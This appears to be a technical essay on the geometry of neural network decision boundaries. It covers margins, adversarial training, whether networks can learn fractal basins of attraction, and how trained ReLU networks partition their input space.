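where w_1 and w_2 are the neurons' weights and b_1 and b_2 their biases. The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows only like ln t. The edge therefore approaches the middle at a rate of 1/ln t for almost every start. Their simulations were often slower still. They argue that larger networks are unlikely to be faster, since they can contain this small one, but they haven't proved it.

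A slow rate doesn't always mean a small margin. If the constant is 1, the edge is at about 0.07 after a million steps, and the margin is 93% of the best possible. Slow drift explains why training doesn't reach the middle, but the tiny margins on photographs must also have another cause, such as reliance on a few features.

For deeper networks, theorists have proved a weaker result. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) shows that a normalised margin rises almost steadily during training, including in networks with shortcut connections between layers. *Position* (2026) cites experiments by Lyu and Li that found such growth on MNIST and CIFAR. This margin compares the scores with the size of the weights and isn't a distance between inputs. Smorodinsky and colleagues cite cases where training meets the conditions for a maximum margin in this sense but leaves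 the edge much closer to the examples than necessary.

For linear classifiers, dividing each step by the current loss shrinks the gap faster, at a rate of 1/t. In a network, however, the resulting large steps can overshoot and permanently switch neurons off.

### Adversarial training

A more direct remedy is to change the objective. Madry and colleagues proposed training on the worst input near each example:

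min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here L is the loss, y is the correct label of x, and δ is a change of size at most ε. At each training step, an inner loop searches for the δ that raises the loss most, by taking gradient steps on the input and pulling the result back whenever it leaves the permitted range. The outer loop then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered input. If an edge passes within ε of an example, the loss on the altered example is high, so training moves the edge away from the example.

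The results can look very human. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Zack M. Davis (2024) describes how Madry and colleagues attacked an MNIST classifier they had trained this way. The classifier held up until the changes reached a Euclidean distance of about 4, by which point the attack was erasing part of the loop of a 9 to make it a 7 or a 4.

The method requires a more complicated edge, which generally takes a larger network. A straight line that separates two sets of points can still cut through the balls of radius ε around them, so the edge may have to bend around the balls. The balls also have to be small enough that those from different classes don't overlap, which on the two spheres means a radius below 0.15.

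Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculated how much ordinary accuracy 186 adversarially trained models lose. The table gives averages, and its last column compares each model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

| Images | Largest change | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
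| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

The CIFAR-10 model most robust to changes of 8/255 labelled 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% of attacked images correctly. The best ordinary model labelled 99.5% of unaltered images correctly. The newest CIFAR-10 models in the comparison date from 2024.

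Accuracy measured under attack is an upper limit on the true accuracy, since a stronger attack may find more errors. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), when Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with a standard set of attacks, most were at least 10 points less robust than their developers had reported. Training against one kind of change gives little protection against others. In a test with nine types of attack at 20 strengths, the worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. Some methods can prove that no change up to a given size alters the label a classifier assigns.

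### Small changes that predict the label

Some adversarial examples may reflect real patterns in the data rather than mistakes about it. Davis describes an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network only on altered images with labels that look wrong to people. For example, a photograph of a bird, changed slightly so that an earlier network took it for a bicycle, would be labeled "bicycle". The new network did well on ordinary photographs, so the small changes must contain patterns that help to tell birds from bicycles, even though people don't notice them. This would also explain why an image that fools one network often fools another.

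On this account, the learned edge fits the labels but differs from the edge people would draw. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Ilyas and colleagues report that ordinary training produced robust classifiers on a data set they had stripped of patterns that predict the labels but that people would not use, so the data clearly matter. They also acknowledge that on a critic's artificial data set, networks became vulnerable only when some labels were wrong or the networks overfit.

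The same explanation can't apply to the spheres, because the attack never leaves the sphere, so the true label stays the same and the network is wrong. Errors on photographs could have both causes, which call for different remedies. More data of the same kind can fix a badly placed axis, but it would only reinforce a pattern that predicts the label.

### The dispute over squiggles

Davis uses this evidence to revisit a 2018 exchange. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in learned boundaries. He thought a powerful search could find them and that more computing power alone would not remove them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that labelling every slightly altered image correctly takes a larger network and more data than labelling most of them correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both. The question matters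 to Davis because a system that searches for the inputs a classifier rates most highly may find its rare errors.

Davis leans towards Christiano's side, mainly because of an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo. They trained image classifiers adversarially, then looked for changes to images that still fooled them, up to a Euclidean distance of 30 (two typical photographs from the same collection are about 130 apart). The changes that fooled these classifiers also changed what people reported seeing, while random changes of the same size had no effect on people.

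Several commenters were less convinced. One suspected that adversarial training makes a system rely less on certain features without fixing the underlying problem. The same commenter doubted that the method could protect a classifier against a very powerful search, because designers must specify in advance which changes to an input are permitted, and they usually assume that these changes leave the label the same. Another pointed out that KataGo, a Go program that learns mainly by playing against itself, is still vulnerable to adversarial opponents.

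A third commenter doubted that most real categories have a smooth edge. Whether a business plan will be profitable might depend on tiny details, as the outcome of Newton's method does. This sensitivity would rarely matter for ordinary plans, but it would matter for plans selected to exploit it. A reply objected that the edge between profitable and unprofitable plans needn't be smooth to be learnable, and that the method fails on the spheres even though their edge is simple.

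Evidence from 2026 partly supports both sides. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was at least 90% confident that it showed a particular class, such as a cat. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images still looked like noise and varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones accepted a narrower range of images, as one would expect if better training gradually corrected the edge. This is only a correlation, and even the most robust networks accepted images that varied in about 250 directions. In one network that was 71% accurate under attack, the images for "horse", "dog" and "deer" were recognisable, but most others looked like noise.

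## Can a network learn a fractal basin, or the rule that generates it?

A model can predict the labels of points in a fractal in two ways. It can interpolate between labelled points, as an image classifier does with photographs, or it can learn the rule that produced the labels and apply it to each new point. Researchers have tried both on basins of attraction and related fractals.

### Learning from labelled points

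Shena and colleagues worked with the Lorenz system, whose state consists of three numbers. In the range they studied, almost every starting point leads to one of two steady states. The edge between the two basins depends on a constant, r, which sets how strongly heat drives convection. The edge is smooth for r below about 13.9, and above that value parts of it become fractal.

For each r, they labelled 100,000 starting points, trained a network on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. Guessing would score 50%, because symmetry makes the two basins equally large. On a flat slice through the space of starting points, the network labelled 97% of points correctly at r = 12 and r = 16, but only 88% at r = 20. Inside the fractal zones, its probabilities were close to 0.5. Accuracy fell by about 8.5 percentage points for every 0.1 increase in basin entropy, which measures how mixed the labels are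 within small boxes.

Shena and colleagues argue that a more complex network would not help substantially, because the difficulty comes from the system itself. This claim goes further than their evidence. The Lorenz equations are deterministic, so every starting point in a fractal zone has a definite label, and a probability of 0.5 reflects a lack of examples nearby. The starting points came from a cube 100 units wide, so 80,000 of them would be about 2.3 units apart if evenly spaced. More examples would settle the labels of the wider stripes, although narrower ones would always remain.

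In *Generative Learning of Separatrices*, Crabtree, Georgiou and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on Newton's basins for z³ = 1, using a 200 × 200 grid of starting points. They then selected the 10% of points on a finer grid where the classifier was least certain, and trained a second network to generate more points like them. The generated points closely matched the uncertain ones, but this compares one network with the other and doesn't measure how well either follows the true edge. Crabtree and colleagues note that a finite network can only give a smoothed version of a fractal edge.

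*Learning with Mandelbrot and Julia* (Tjahjono, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compares methods directly. The Mandelbrot set consists of the complex numbers c for which repeatedly applying z → z² + c, starting from z = 0, never leads to infinity, so its labels depend on a constant in the rule. For a Julia set, c is fixed and the starting point varies, so the points that escape form the basin of infinity.

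They trained seven methods on 10,000 points each, tested them on a million, and repeated this ten times. Each input included the first four terms of the sequence, so the methods didn't have to compute the first few steps. In a separate test, all the points came from squares 0.07 wide around points on the edge of the Mandelbrot set.

| Method | Mandelbrot set | Julia set | Near the Mandelbrot edge |
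|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.6% | 89.7% | 93.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 95.8% | 87.5% | 91.2% |
| Decision tree | 94.4% | 82.5% | 91.1% |
| Feed-forward network | 94.9% | 85.7% | 82.5% |
| Convolutional network | 92.4% | 87.1% | 82.5% |
| Recurrent network | 87.1% | 86.0% | 82.5% |
| Two-way recurrent network | 89.6% | 86.3% | 82.5% |

Near the edge, 82.5% of the points escape to infinity. All four networks labeled every point "unbounded", so they scored exactly 82.5%. Tjahjono and colleagues blame the imbalance between the two labels. But the other three methods had equally unbalanced examples and made at most about half as many errors, so the examples contained enough information to do better.

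The networks or their training must therefore have caused the failure. The feed-forward network had only 7 hidden neurons, which may be too few to represent a useful boundary. The recurrent networks had 50 per layer, so optimisation error is a more likely cause there. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, and larger networks with better training might avoid the collapse.

Nearest neighbours did surprisingly well for such a rough edge. Mitsuhiro Shishikura proved in the 1990s that the edge of the Mandelbrot set has dimension 2, the highest possible in a plane, which makes its uncertainty exponent α zero. But α describes the limit as the scale shrinks to zero, and with 10,000 examples most of the score still depends on large, solid areas.

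### Fourier features and graded targets

The blog post *Can a Neural Network Predict the Mandelbrot set?* describes two ways to get a sharper picture. A network that receives only a point's coordinates learns the set's broad outline first and blurs the edge, as spectral bias would suggest. The post therefore replaces the coordinates v = (x, y) with 256 pairs of waves,

sin(2πb·v) and cos(2πb·v),

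each with its own random vector b. These are Fourier features. To produce a rapid change from plain coordinates, a network has to combine many sharp bends, but with fast waves among its inputs it needs only moderate weights. Of two networks that differed only in their inputs, the one with Fourier features developed sharp structures much earlier. The post judges this by eye and gives no accuracy figures.

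The other change is to the target, which the post sets to 1 for points inside the set and exp(−μ/5) for points outside, where μ is a smoothed count of the steps before the sequence escapes. The number of steps gives a rough idea of how close a point is to the edge, which a label of "inside" or "outside" does not.

This target falls towards 0 as one approaches the set from outside, then jumps to 1 inside it. The formula gives about 0.67 to a point that escapes after 2 steps and 0.00005 to one that escapes after 50. This doesn't match the post's description of a target that fades gradually with distance from the edge. The network still gets useful information from the gradual change outside the set.

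Neither method can capture the whole fractal. With the post's settings, the fastest wave typically repeats about every 0.04 units. Later layers can sharpen the result somewhat. Faster waves would allow finer detail, but only if the examples were dense enough to show it. The post's 180,000 points across the whole window are about 0.006 units apart, and waves much shorter than that could fit the examples and still be wrong between them. Counting also stops at 120 steps, so the targets leave out any detail that takes longer to appear.

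These methods therefore let a network resolve finer detail, but the gains are limited for a fractal edge. Making the smallest scale it can resolve ten times finer reduces the errors by a factor of 10^α, or about 3.7 for Newton's basins. In the plane, it also takes about 100 times as many examples.

### Measuring a fractal from its picture

Other networks take a finished picture of the basins as input and estimate how rough the edges are. In *Characterization of Fractal Basins Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Valle, Wagemakers and colleagues (2022) trained an image network on pictures of the Duffing oscillator's basins. On 1,102 new pictures, its estimates of the fractal dimension had a typical error of 0.012. Each estimate took 0.4 seconds, compared with 4.7 seconds for box counting.

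The network has to recognise how intricate a pattern is, which is a different task from learning a basin. A conventional program had already labelled all the million starting points in each picture, and the network can judge the pattern's intricacy without being able to predict the label of any point.

Valle, Wagemakers and Sanjuán extended the method to basin entropy and the Wada property in *Deep Learning-based Analysis of Basins of Attraction* (2024). They trained on pictures from the Duffing oscillator and Newton's method, and kept those of a magnetic pendulum for testing. Their *From Basins to safe sets* (2026) lists the automatic recognition of riddled basins as an open problem.

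### Learning one step and repeating it

Newton's braids are complicated, but the formula behind them is short. Suppose a learner knows that each new guess has the form

az + b/z²,

with two unknown real numbers a and b. The start −0.5 + 0.2i goes to 0.499 + 0.926i. Matching the real and imaginary parts gives two equations, whose solution is a = 2/3 and b = 1/3, to about three decimals. After observing a single step, the learner can label almost the whole plane by repeating the formula.

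A network can also learn to approximate a step without being given its form. In *Visual Exploration of Gradient Descent (many images)*, silentbob (2025) trained small networks to multiply two complex numbers, using about 3,300 examples, and then drew the Mandelbrot set with the learned multiplication in place of exact multiplication. The training examples contained no information about which points belong to the set.

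The best results came from networks with three hidden layers and 1,392 weights. A ReLU network with a mean squared error of 0.34 produced an image that only distantly resembled the set. A network with a smooth activation function, SiLU, had an error of 0.11 and reproduced the set almost correctly. Even under magnification, many of the right shapes appeared, though slightly out of place. The Fourier-feature network has about 329,000 weights. The share of points labelled correctly is not reported for either experiment.

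silentbob suspects that smoothness matters more than the average error, because a ReLU network approximates multiplication with flat pieces that don't rotate and stretch points in the right way. There is some evidence for this. During training, the SiLU network drew a recognisable Mandelbrot set while its error was still much higher than the final error of the ReLU network.

### What an error in the step costs

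Suppose a learned step is wrong by at most δ everywhere, and the true step triples small distances. An error of δ in the first step has the same effect as moving the starting point by δ/3, because the true step would triple that distance. An error in the second step is equivalent to moving the start by δ/9, one in the third step by δ/27, and so on. Altogether, the equivalent move is at most

δ/3 + δ/9 + δ/27 + … = δ/2.

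If the true step stretches distances by a factor λ instead of 3, the total is δ/(λ − 1). The learned process therefore ends where the true one would have ended from a slightly different start. This can change the label only if the true boundary is within that distance, so the formula for uncertain starts gives

share of wrong labels ∝ δ^α.

If a network learns the rule and applies it repeatedly, its path soon separates from the true one, even with the same starting point, but most points still get the correct label. For the basins of Newton's method, making the learned step ten times more accurate should reduce the number of wrong labels by a factor of about 3.7.

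This heuristic relies on several assumptions. The stretching factor λ must stay well above 1 near the boundary, since δ/(λ − 1) becomes large as λ approaches 1. Many systems also stretch some directions while shrinking others. Mathematicians have proved that true paths stay close to slightly wrong ones when this happens uniformly, but real systems are often less regular. The learned process must also have the same attractors as the true one. Finally, δ is the largest error anywhere, but training usually reduces the average error, so the learned step may still be badly wrong in a small region that many paths cross.

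If the assumptions hold, learning the step can take far less data than learning the labels. From n exact examples spread evenly over D dimensions, good methods can learn a function of smoothness s to within about n^(−s/D). The share of wrong labels is then about

n^(−sα/D).

A nearest-neighbour classifier trained on labels follows the same formula with s = 1. For Newton's basins, that classifier needs about 3,200 times as much data to cut errors tenfold, while learning a step with s = 4 would take only about 8 times as much. The learner needs less data because it now approximates a smooth function, although the labels are as rough as before.

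### Training through many steps

One way to learn a step is to run it T times, compare the final result with the correct label, and use gradient descent through the whole run to adjust the weights. By the chain rule, the effect of an early step on the result is multiplied by one factor for each later step, equal to the amount that step stretches small differences. If 50 later steps each double them, the product is about 10^15. This is called the exploding gradient problem.

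Gradients through repeated Newton steps can be very small or very large. On the path from −0.5 + 0.2i, the first three steps together stretch small differences about 60-fold. Later steps near the root shrink them to almost nothing, so for most starting points a small change in the learned step has almost no effect on the result. Starting points very close to the boundary can have enormous gradients. A few of them in a batch can determine the direction of the update, even though that direction may be useful only for a tiny change in the weights.

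Training through many time steps can still work if the dynamics are well behaved. In *Train Stochastic Non Linear Coupled ODEs to Classify and Generate* (2025), each input is the starting state of a dynamical system, and its label is the attractor the system reaches. Training passes gradients back through every time step. Because training also shapes the basins, the system doesn't have to reproduce an existing fractal.

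A classifier can also be trained without gradients. In *Neurosymbolic Rabbit Brain*, Chan built one from two Julia-set rules and fitted its eight parameters with an evolution strategy, which tries random variations and favours the better ones. On a standard test with two interlocking spirals, it scored 54%, or 62% with several refinements, compared with about 50% for a linear classifier. The low scores may be due more to the model having only eight parameters than to the training method.

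If the data include the intermediate states x_0, x_1, x_2 and so on, the learner can treat each step as a separate example. For a learned step G, training then minimises

Σ ‖G(x_t) − x_{t+1}‖².

Each term contains G only once, so there is no long product of stretching factors.

Parity, the product of a hidden set of ±1 bits, shows how much intermediate steps can help a learner. If 10 of 30 bits are hidden, there are about 30 million possible sets. Suppose the data also include the running product after each hidden bit. Each running product is the previous one times one more bit, so the learner has only 30 candidates to check at each step. The right bit fits every example, while a wrong one fits each random example with probability 1/2 and has about a one-in-a-million chance of fitting 20. Finding all 10 bits this way takes at most 300 checks, instead of the 30 million needed to test every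 set.

Gradient descent benefits for the same reason. If a network can multiply the running product by an input bit, multiplying by the correct bit gives a correlation of 1 with the next value, and multiplying by any other bit gives zero. The theorem by Abbe and colleagues on staircase functions relies on a similar structure.

### The magnetic pendulum

Step-by-step training avoids computing a gradient through a long trajectory, but the learned step must still lead to the right basin when it is applied repeatedly to its own output. Zhang and Cornelius (2022), in *Catch-22s of Reservoir Computing*, tested this on an iron bob that swings above three magnets until friction brings it to rest above one of them. The basins are so intertwined that they look fractal across many scales, although the boundary is not a true fractal.

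They used reservoir computing, in which a recurrent network, the reservoir, has fixed random connections and training sets only the output weights. Linear regression finds the best output weights directly, so poor predictions can't come from gradient descent getting stuck.

A standard reservoir first needs a warm-up on part of the true path. Zhang and Cornelius trained reservoirs of 300 units on a single path, tuned the settings for that path, and tested whether they could reproduce it. In the main example, they could do so only after a warm-up of about 6 time units. By then, the pendulum had nearly lost the energy it needed to escape its magnet, so the warm-up data almost revealed where it would settle. Doubling the number of units didn't help.

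They then tried next-generation reservoir computing, which replaces the random network with a chosen list of functions. It predicts the change from one state to the next as a weighted sum of these functions and needs only a few states as warm-up. The table shows how the choice of functions affected predictions for starting points in a square 3 units wide. Random guesses would be right 33% of the time.

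| Functions in the model | Correct basin |
|---|---|
| Polynomials up to degree 3 | Most paths ran off to infinity |
| 1,000 functions shaped like a magnet's pull, with random centres | 53.4% |
| Exact forces | 98.6% |
| Exact forces, trained on one path | 85.0% |
| Forces with the magnets misplaced by up to 0.01 | Below 50% |

The model with 1,000 functions had a typical error of only 0.0005 on the training data. During training, it started each step from the true state, but when run on its own, it started from its previous prediction, so small errors could build up and lead it to the wrong magnet. Models of all three main kinds sometimes predicted the wrong basin even for starting points from their own training data.

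A misplacement of 0.01 is about 1% of the distance between magnets, but it can change the force by much more because the bob hangs only 0.2 units above the magnets, where the pull changes steeply. Moving a magnet by 0.01 changes the sideways force directly above it by about 13% of the strongest sideways pull it exerts, before any correction by regression. But even misplacements of about 0.00001 had a noticeable effect. The errors grow with δ, as the heuristic predicts, but the experiment doesn't test the power α, which for this pendulum changes with scale.

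A basin can be hard to learn even when its shape looks simple. Zhang and Cornelius also studied rings of coupled oscillators. With nine oscillators, the basins had simple shapes in the slice they examined, but models using polynomials or sines and cosines of single angles did about as badly as guessing. A model with the exact terms, which are sines of the differences between neighbouring angles, was right more than 99% of the time. With 83 oscillators and more complicated basins, it still reached 97.5% after training on 1,000 paths, which is too few for any method that has to fill 83 dimensions with labelled examples.

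Simpler edges did help with the pendulum, though. When Zhang and Cornelius raised the bob, the basins became less intricate and the model with randomly placed functions improved considerably. The model with polynomials failed even on the simplest basins they tested.

*Tailored minimal reservoir computing* (2025) also found that the form of the step matters for the Lorenz system, whose equations contain products of two variables. Short-term forecasts were best when the power used in the reservoir's output was 2, matching the degree of those products. The long-term shape of the motion was correct even when the power was slightly too high. Predicting a basin is closer to the short-term task, because the path before the system settles decides where it ends.

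### Basins missing from the training data

In *Learning Beyond Experience*, Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025) got better results from standard reservoirs without giving them the exact forces. They trained each reservoir on many separate paths from one basin and tested it on every basin. A classifier trained on labelled points from one basin would have only one label to learn, so it could never predict the others.

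Norton and colleagues began with an unforced Duffing oscillator, which has two resting positions and a smooth edge between their basins. A reservoir of 75 units, trained on 10 paths to one resting position, correctly inferred the other. It needed only 10 observations of a new path and made most of its errors near the edge. But the training paths had to start far enough from the resting positions. When the researchers drew starting points from a square 8 units wide instead of 20, the reservoir predicted a resting position that didn't exist.

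The magnetic pendulum required a reservoir of 2,500 units, 100 training paths and 100 observations of each new path. The reservoir predicted the correct magnet 67% of the time, compared with 47% for guessing the magnet nearest to the bob at the end of the observations. The predicted basins had the right overall structure, and only 9 of 90,000 predicted paths ended at an attractor the pendulum doesn't have. Individual predictions were least reliable in the outer areas, where the basins are most intertwined.

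Training on one basin can be enough to predict the others because the same forces act everywhere. Before a path settles above one magnet, it often passes near the others, which provides information about their pull. But Norton and colleagues acknowledge that the motion in one region doesn't generally determine the motion elsewhere. They suggest that the regression may favour simple solutions, which happen to extend correctly to the unseen basins, but they don't yet have a theory of when this works.

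There are also few other results to compare with theirs. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024) treats an unseen basin as a shift between training and test data, and notes that researchers had overwhelmingly tested their methods on systems with a single attractor. Every starting point in such a system has the same label, so a model can reproduce the long-term motion well without choosing between basins.

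## What shape do the decision regions of trained networks have?

A finite ReLU network can approximate a fractal edge only down to some scale, because its decision boundary consists of finitely many flat pieces. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) explains that the places where units switch on or off divide the input space into finitely many convex blocks, called linear regions. Within each region, every class score is a linear function of the input, so two scores can tie only along a flat surface, unless they are equal throughout the region. With n inputs, the boundary therefore has box dimension n − 1, like any smooth edge.

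Networks with smooth units have curved boundaries. The blog post *The Geometry of Adversarial Perturbations* points out that these also look flat under enough magnification, though they may look "almost fractal-like" at the scales people care about. Similarly, the function 100 sin(100x) is smooth but oscillates about 16 times between 0 and 1.

A ReLU network needs roughly ε^(−1.42) flat pieces to follow the edge of the basins of Newton's method for z³ = 1 down to a scale ε, because covering the edge takes about that many boxes of side ε. That is about 700 pieces for ε = 0.01 and 18,000 for ε = 0.001.

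### Possible regions and actual regions

Depth allows an enormous number of linear regions. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, proved a limit for the number of pieces along a straight line through the input space. On any stretch where its input is linear, a ReLU unit can switch at most once, so a layer of w units cuts each stretch into at most w + 1 pieces. Layers of w_1, …, w_L units can therefore cut the line into at most

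(w_1 + 1)(w_2 + 1)⋯(w_L + 1)

pieces. For 96 units in a single layer, the limit is 97. For three layers of 32 it is 35,937, and for six layers of 16 it is about 24 million.

Typical networks come nowhere near these limits. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that, with random initial weights, the average number of pieces along a line grows only in proportion to the total number of units. To produce exponentially many pieces, units in later layers would have to switch on and off repeatedly along the line, which requires their inputs to rise and fall repeatedly across the units' thresholds. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) argue in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that random weights rarely produce this behavior and that gradient descent has difficulty learning it.

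A network of N units should have about N²/2 regions in a plane through the input space, whatever its depth, so three layers of 20 units should give about 1,800. When networks were trained on MNIST, the count started close to this prediction, fell slightly and then recovered.

Training on a harder task can even reduce the number of regions. Qi and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 32 units on random points in a square with random labels, and counted every region in the square. The network started with about 1,150 regions. After 50,000 passes through the data, it had about 4,200 when trained on 500 points, 1,900 with 2,000 points, and only 41 with 10,000. The same architecture can produce more than 41 regions, so training caused the drop. But the network has only about 2,300 weights and random labels follow no pattern, so it probably couldn't have fitted all 10,000 labels.

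Another experiment by Qi and colleagues gives clearer evidence about training. They trained three-layer networks of up to 192 units to reproduce chains of straight segments with an error of at most 0.02. For a chain of 16 segments, networks needed 144 units for at least two of three runs to succeed. For 24 segments, no size met this standard. Yet 24 units in the first layer are enough to draw such a chain exactly, and the later layers would only have to pass the result on. The larger networks could therefore represent the target, but training didn't produce it. This result, from a regression task with one input, supports the view that gradient descent misses fine detail.

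### Pieces of the boundary

The decision boundary passes through only some of the linear regions. Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023), in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, counted the boundary's flat pieces in small trained networks. The table shows their averages over ten runs for a network with two layers of 30 units, trained on two classes arranged in a spiral.

| Training | Boundary pieces | Linear regions | Test accuracy |
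|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 90 | 2,432 | 50.2% |
| Ordinary | 377 | 1,915 | 93.6% |
| Random noise added to inputs | 272 | 1,493 | 99.2% |
| Adversarial | 259 | 1,241 | 99.4% |

Keeping a boundary away from the examples generally requires a more complicated shape than just separating them. The number of pieces could still drop after adversarial training because ordinary training doesn't find the simplest separating boundary. On the spiral, it probably added bends that the data didn't require. On an easier task, where ordinary training already reached 100% accuracy, adversarial training only reduced the number from 43 to 36. Piwek and colleagues acknowledge that counting pieces ignores their lengths and arrangement.

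In work by Humayun and colleagues, cited in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026), the linear regions moved away from the examples and towards the decision boundary late in training. This put more of the network's bends where the label changes.

These counts suggest that a shortage of pieces is not the main obstacle to copying Newton's basins. Following the edge at a scale ten times finer takes about 26 times as many pieces. If a network with N units has about N²/2 regions and the boundary crosses a constant share of them, it needs only about five times as many units to supply those pieces. The finer scale also requires about 100 times as many examples, and training still has to put the pieces in the right places.

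Counting every linear region exactly is impractical for large image classifiers. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) does this for networks trained on MNIST, but they had at most 22 hidden units. For larger networks, researchers measure the boundary around selected images instead.

### The boundary around photographs

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 test images from CIFAR-10, ten from each class, all of which their networks labelled correctly. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that produces any wrong label while keeping every pixel value in its permitted range. They then searched for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, then the shortest at right angles to both, and so on until they had 50 directions.

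They compared two copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained adversarially against changes of length up to 0.5. The table shows the share of the 100 images that lay within a given distance of the boundary, calculated from the accuracies they report.

| Distance | Ordinary, direction 1 | Ordinary, direction 10 | Adversarial, direction 1 | Adversarial, direction 10 |
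|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

A change of length 0.1, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in an image, alters each number by less than half a level, out of the 256 levels an image file can store. With ordinary training, a typical image was only slightly more than 0.1 from the boundary. Adversarial training increased the typical distance to between 0.5 and 1. (The paper's measurements show this increase, although its abstract describes the distances as shrinking.) All these measured distances are upper limits, since the search may miss a closer point on the boundary.

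Flat boundaries could not easily produce fifty close directions. With ten labels, nine are incorrect. If the boundary between the correct label and each incorrect one were a single flat surface, only about nine perpendicular directions could lead to a nearby crossing, because any direction perpendicular to all nine would run parallel to every surface. The boundary must therefore bend around the image.

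To measure how far the boundary is between these directions, Paiton and colleagues drew random directions from the space spanned by the first few, and then from larger spaces of up to 50 dimensions. They located the boundary along each random direction by repeated halving. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly as they added dimensions, and most of the growth came from the first few dimensions. The boundary was only occasionally much farther away between two of the original directions than along them.

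Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples fill large continuous areas, which contradicts earlier suggestions that they are isolated or that sharp spikes in the boundary cause them. The smooth growth also fits poorly with the blog post's picture of a wrinkled boundary. However, repeated halving finds only one boundary crossing per line, so it could miss a thin sliver of another label closer to the image. They also left out directions in which the boundary lay outside the permitted pixel range, which excluded up to 60% of directions for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the other.

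They measured curvature on 50 of the images, using ten directions for each. Near a boundary point, one can rotate the coordinates so that the boundary is level at that point and describe its height by a function g. The eigenvalues of g's matrix of second derivatives at the point are the principal curvatures, one for each of 3,071 mutually perpendicular directions along the boundary. Each has size 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle that best fits the bend in that direction, so a flat boundary has a curvature of 0. Some earlier formulas did not divide by the size of the score gradient, so doubling all of a network's scores would double the estimated curvature without moving the boundary.

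The decision boundary of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces and bends only at the creases between them. Paiton and colleagues therefore measured curvature in networks with a smooth unit, ELU. At every point they measured, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It curved more in directions where it was close to the image than in random directions. Adversarial training made it flatter, both near altered images and between pairs of test images.

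The training method affected the distances much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. After ordinary training, the larger WideResNet-70-16 had nearly the same distances as ResNet-50. After adversarial training, its distances were larger than ResNet-50's, but this difference was much smaller than the one between training methods. Paiton and colleagues used only one copy of each CIFAR-10 network, though MNIST networks from five random starts gave similar results.

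Adversarial training also made the nearby wrong labels more varied for eight of the ten classes in ResNet-50 and six of the ten in the larger network. Paiton and colleagues interpret this as a weaker link between closeness to the boundary and similarity of meaning.

### Are the regions connected?

Each basin of Newton's method for z³ = 1 consists of infinitely many separate patches. A network can copy the larger patches only if its own decision regions can have separate parts.

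A network's final scores are linear functions of the last hidden layer's outputs, so each label gets a single convex cell in that layer's space. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) describes these cells as a Voronoi partition, which assigns every point to the nearest of several centres. If a label's region in input space is split into separate pieces, the split must come from the earlier layers.

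Some architectures cannot produce disconnected decision regions. *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018) cites a result by Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein that certain networks have connected decision regions if they use leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative inputs instead of setting them to 0. The reason is easiest to see when every hidden layer has as many units as there are inputs and an invertible weight matrix. Each layer can then be undone, so the hidden layers deform the input space without tearing it or folding it onto itself. Undoing them turns each convex cell into one connected region. Such a network, however deep, can only approximate separate patches by joining them with thin bridges.

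Wider networks don't have this restriction. With one input x, two ReLU units can compute |x|, and the rule "|x| > 1" gives one label two separate regions. Image networks usually have far more units in their early layers than inputs, so a label's region can have separate parts in them too. *The Geometry of Adversarial Perturbations* conjectures, without measurements, that each label's region has many separate parts. A two-dimensional slice can't show that parts are separate, because patches that look separate in the slice may join through the other 3,070 dimensions.

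### Where a network is most sensitive

In a dynamical system, nearby starting points on opposite sides of a basin boundary end up far apart. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, studied whether something similar happens in classifiers, with the layers as steps in time. If k layers multiply a tiny change in the input by at most σ, the largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent is

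λ = (log σ)/k.

Earlier experiments had found high values along decision boundaries. Panahi and colleagues worked out when this must happen, starting with two classes that form bell-shaped clouds of equal size and spread. Let r be the distance from the line midway between them, with a minus sign on one side. The best estimate of the probability of one class is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−αr)),

where α is larger when the clouds are farther apart or narrower. The slope of p is αp(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 1/2, so the sensitivity always peaks on the boundary.

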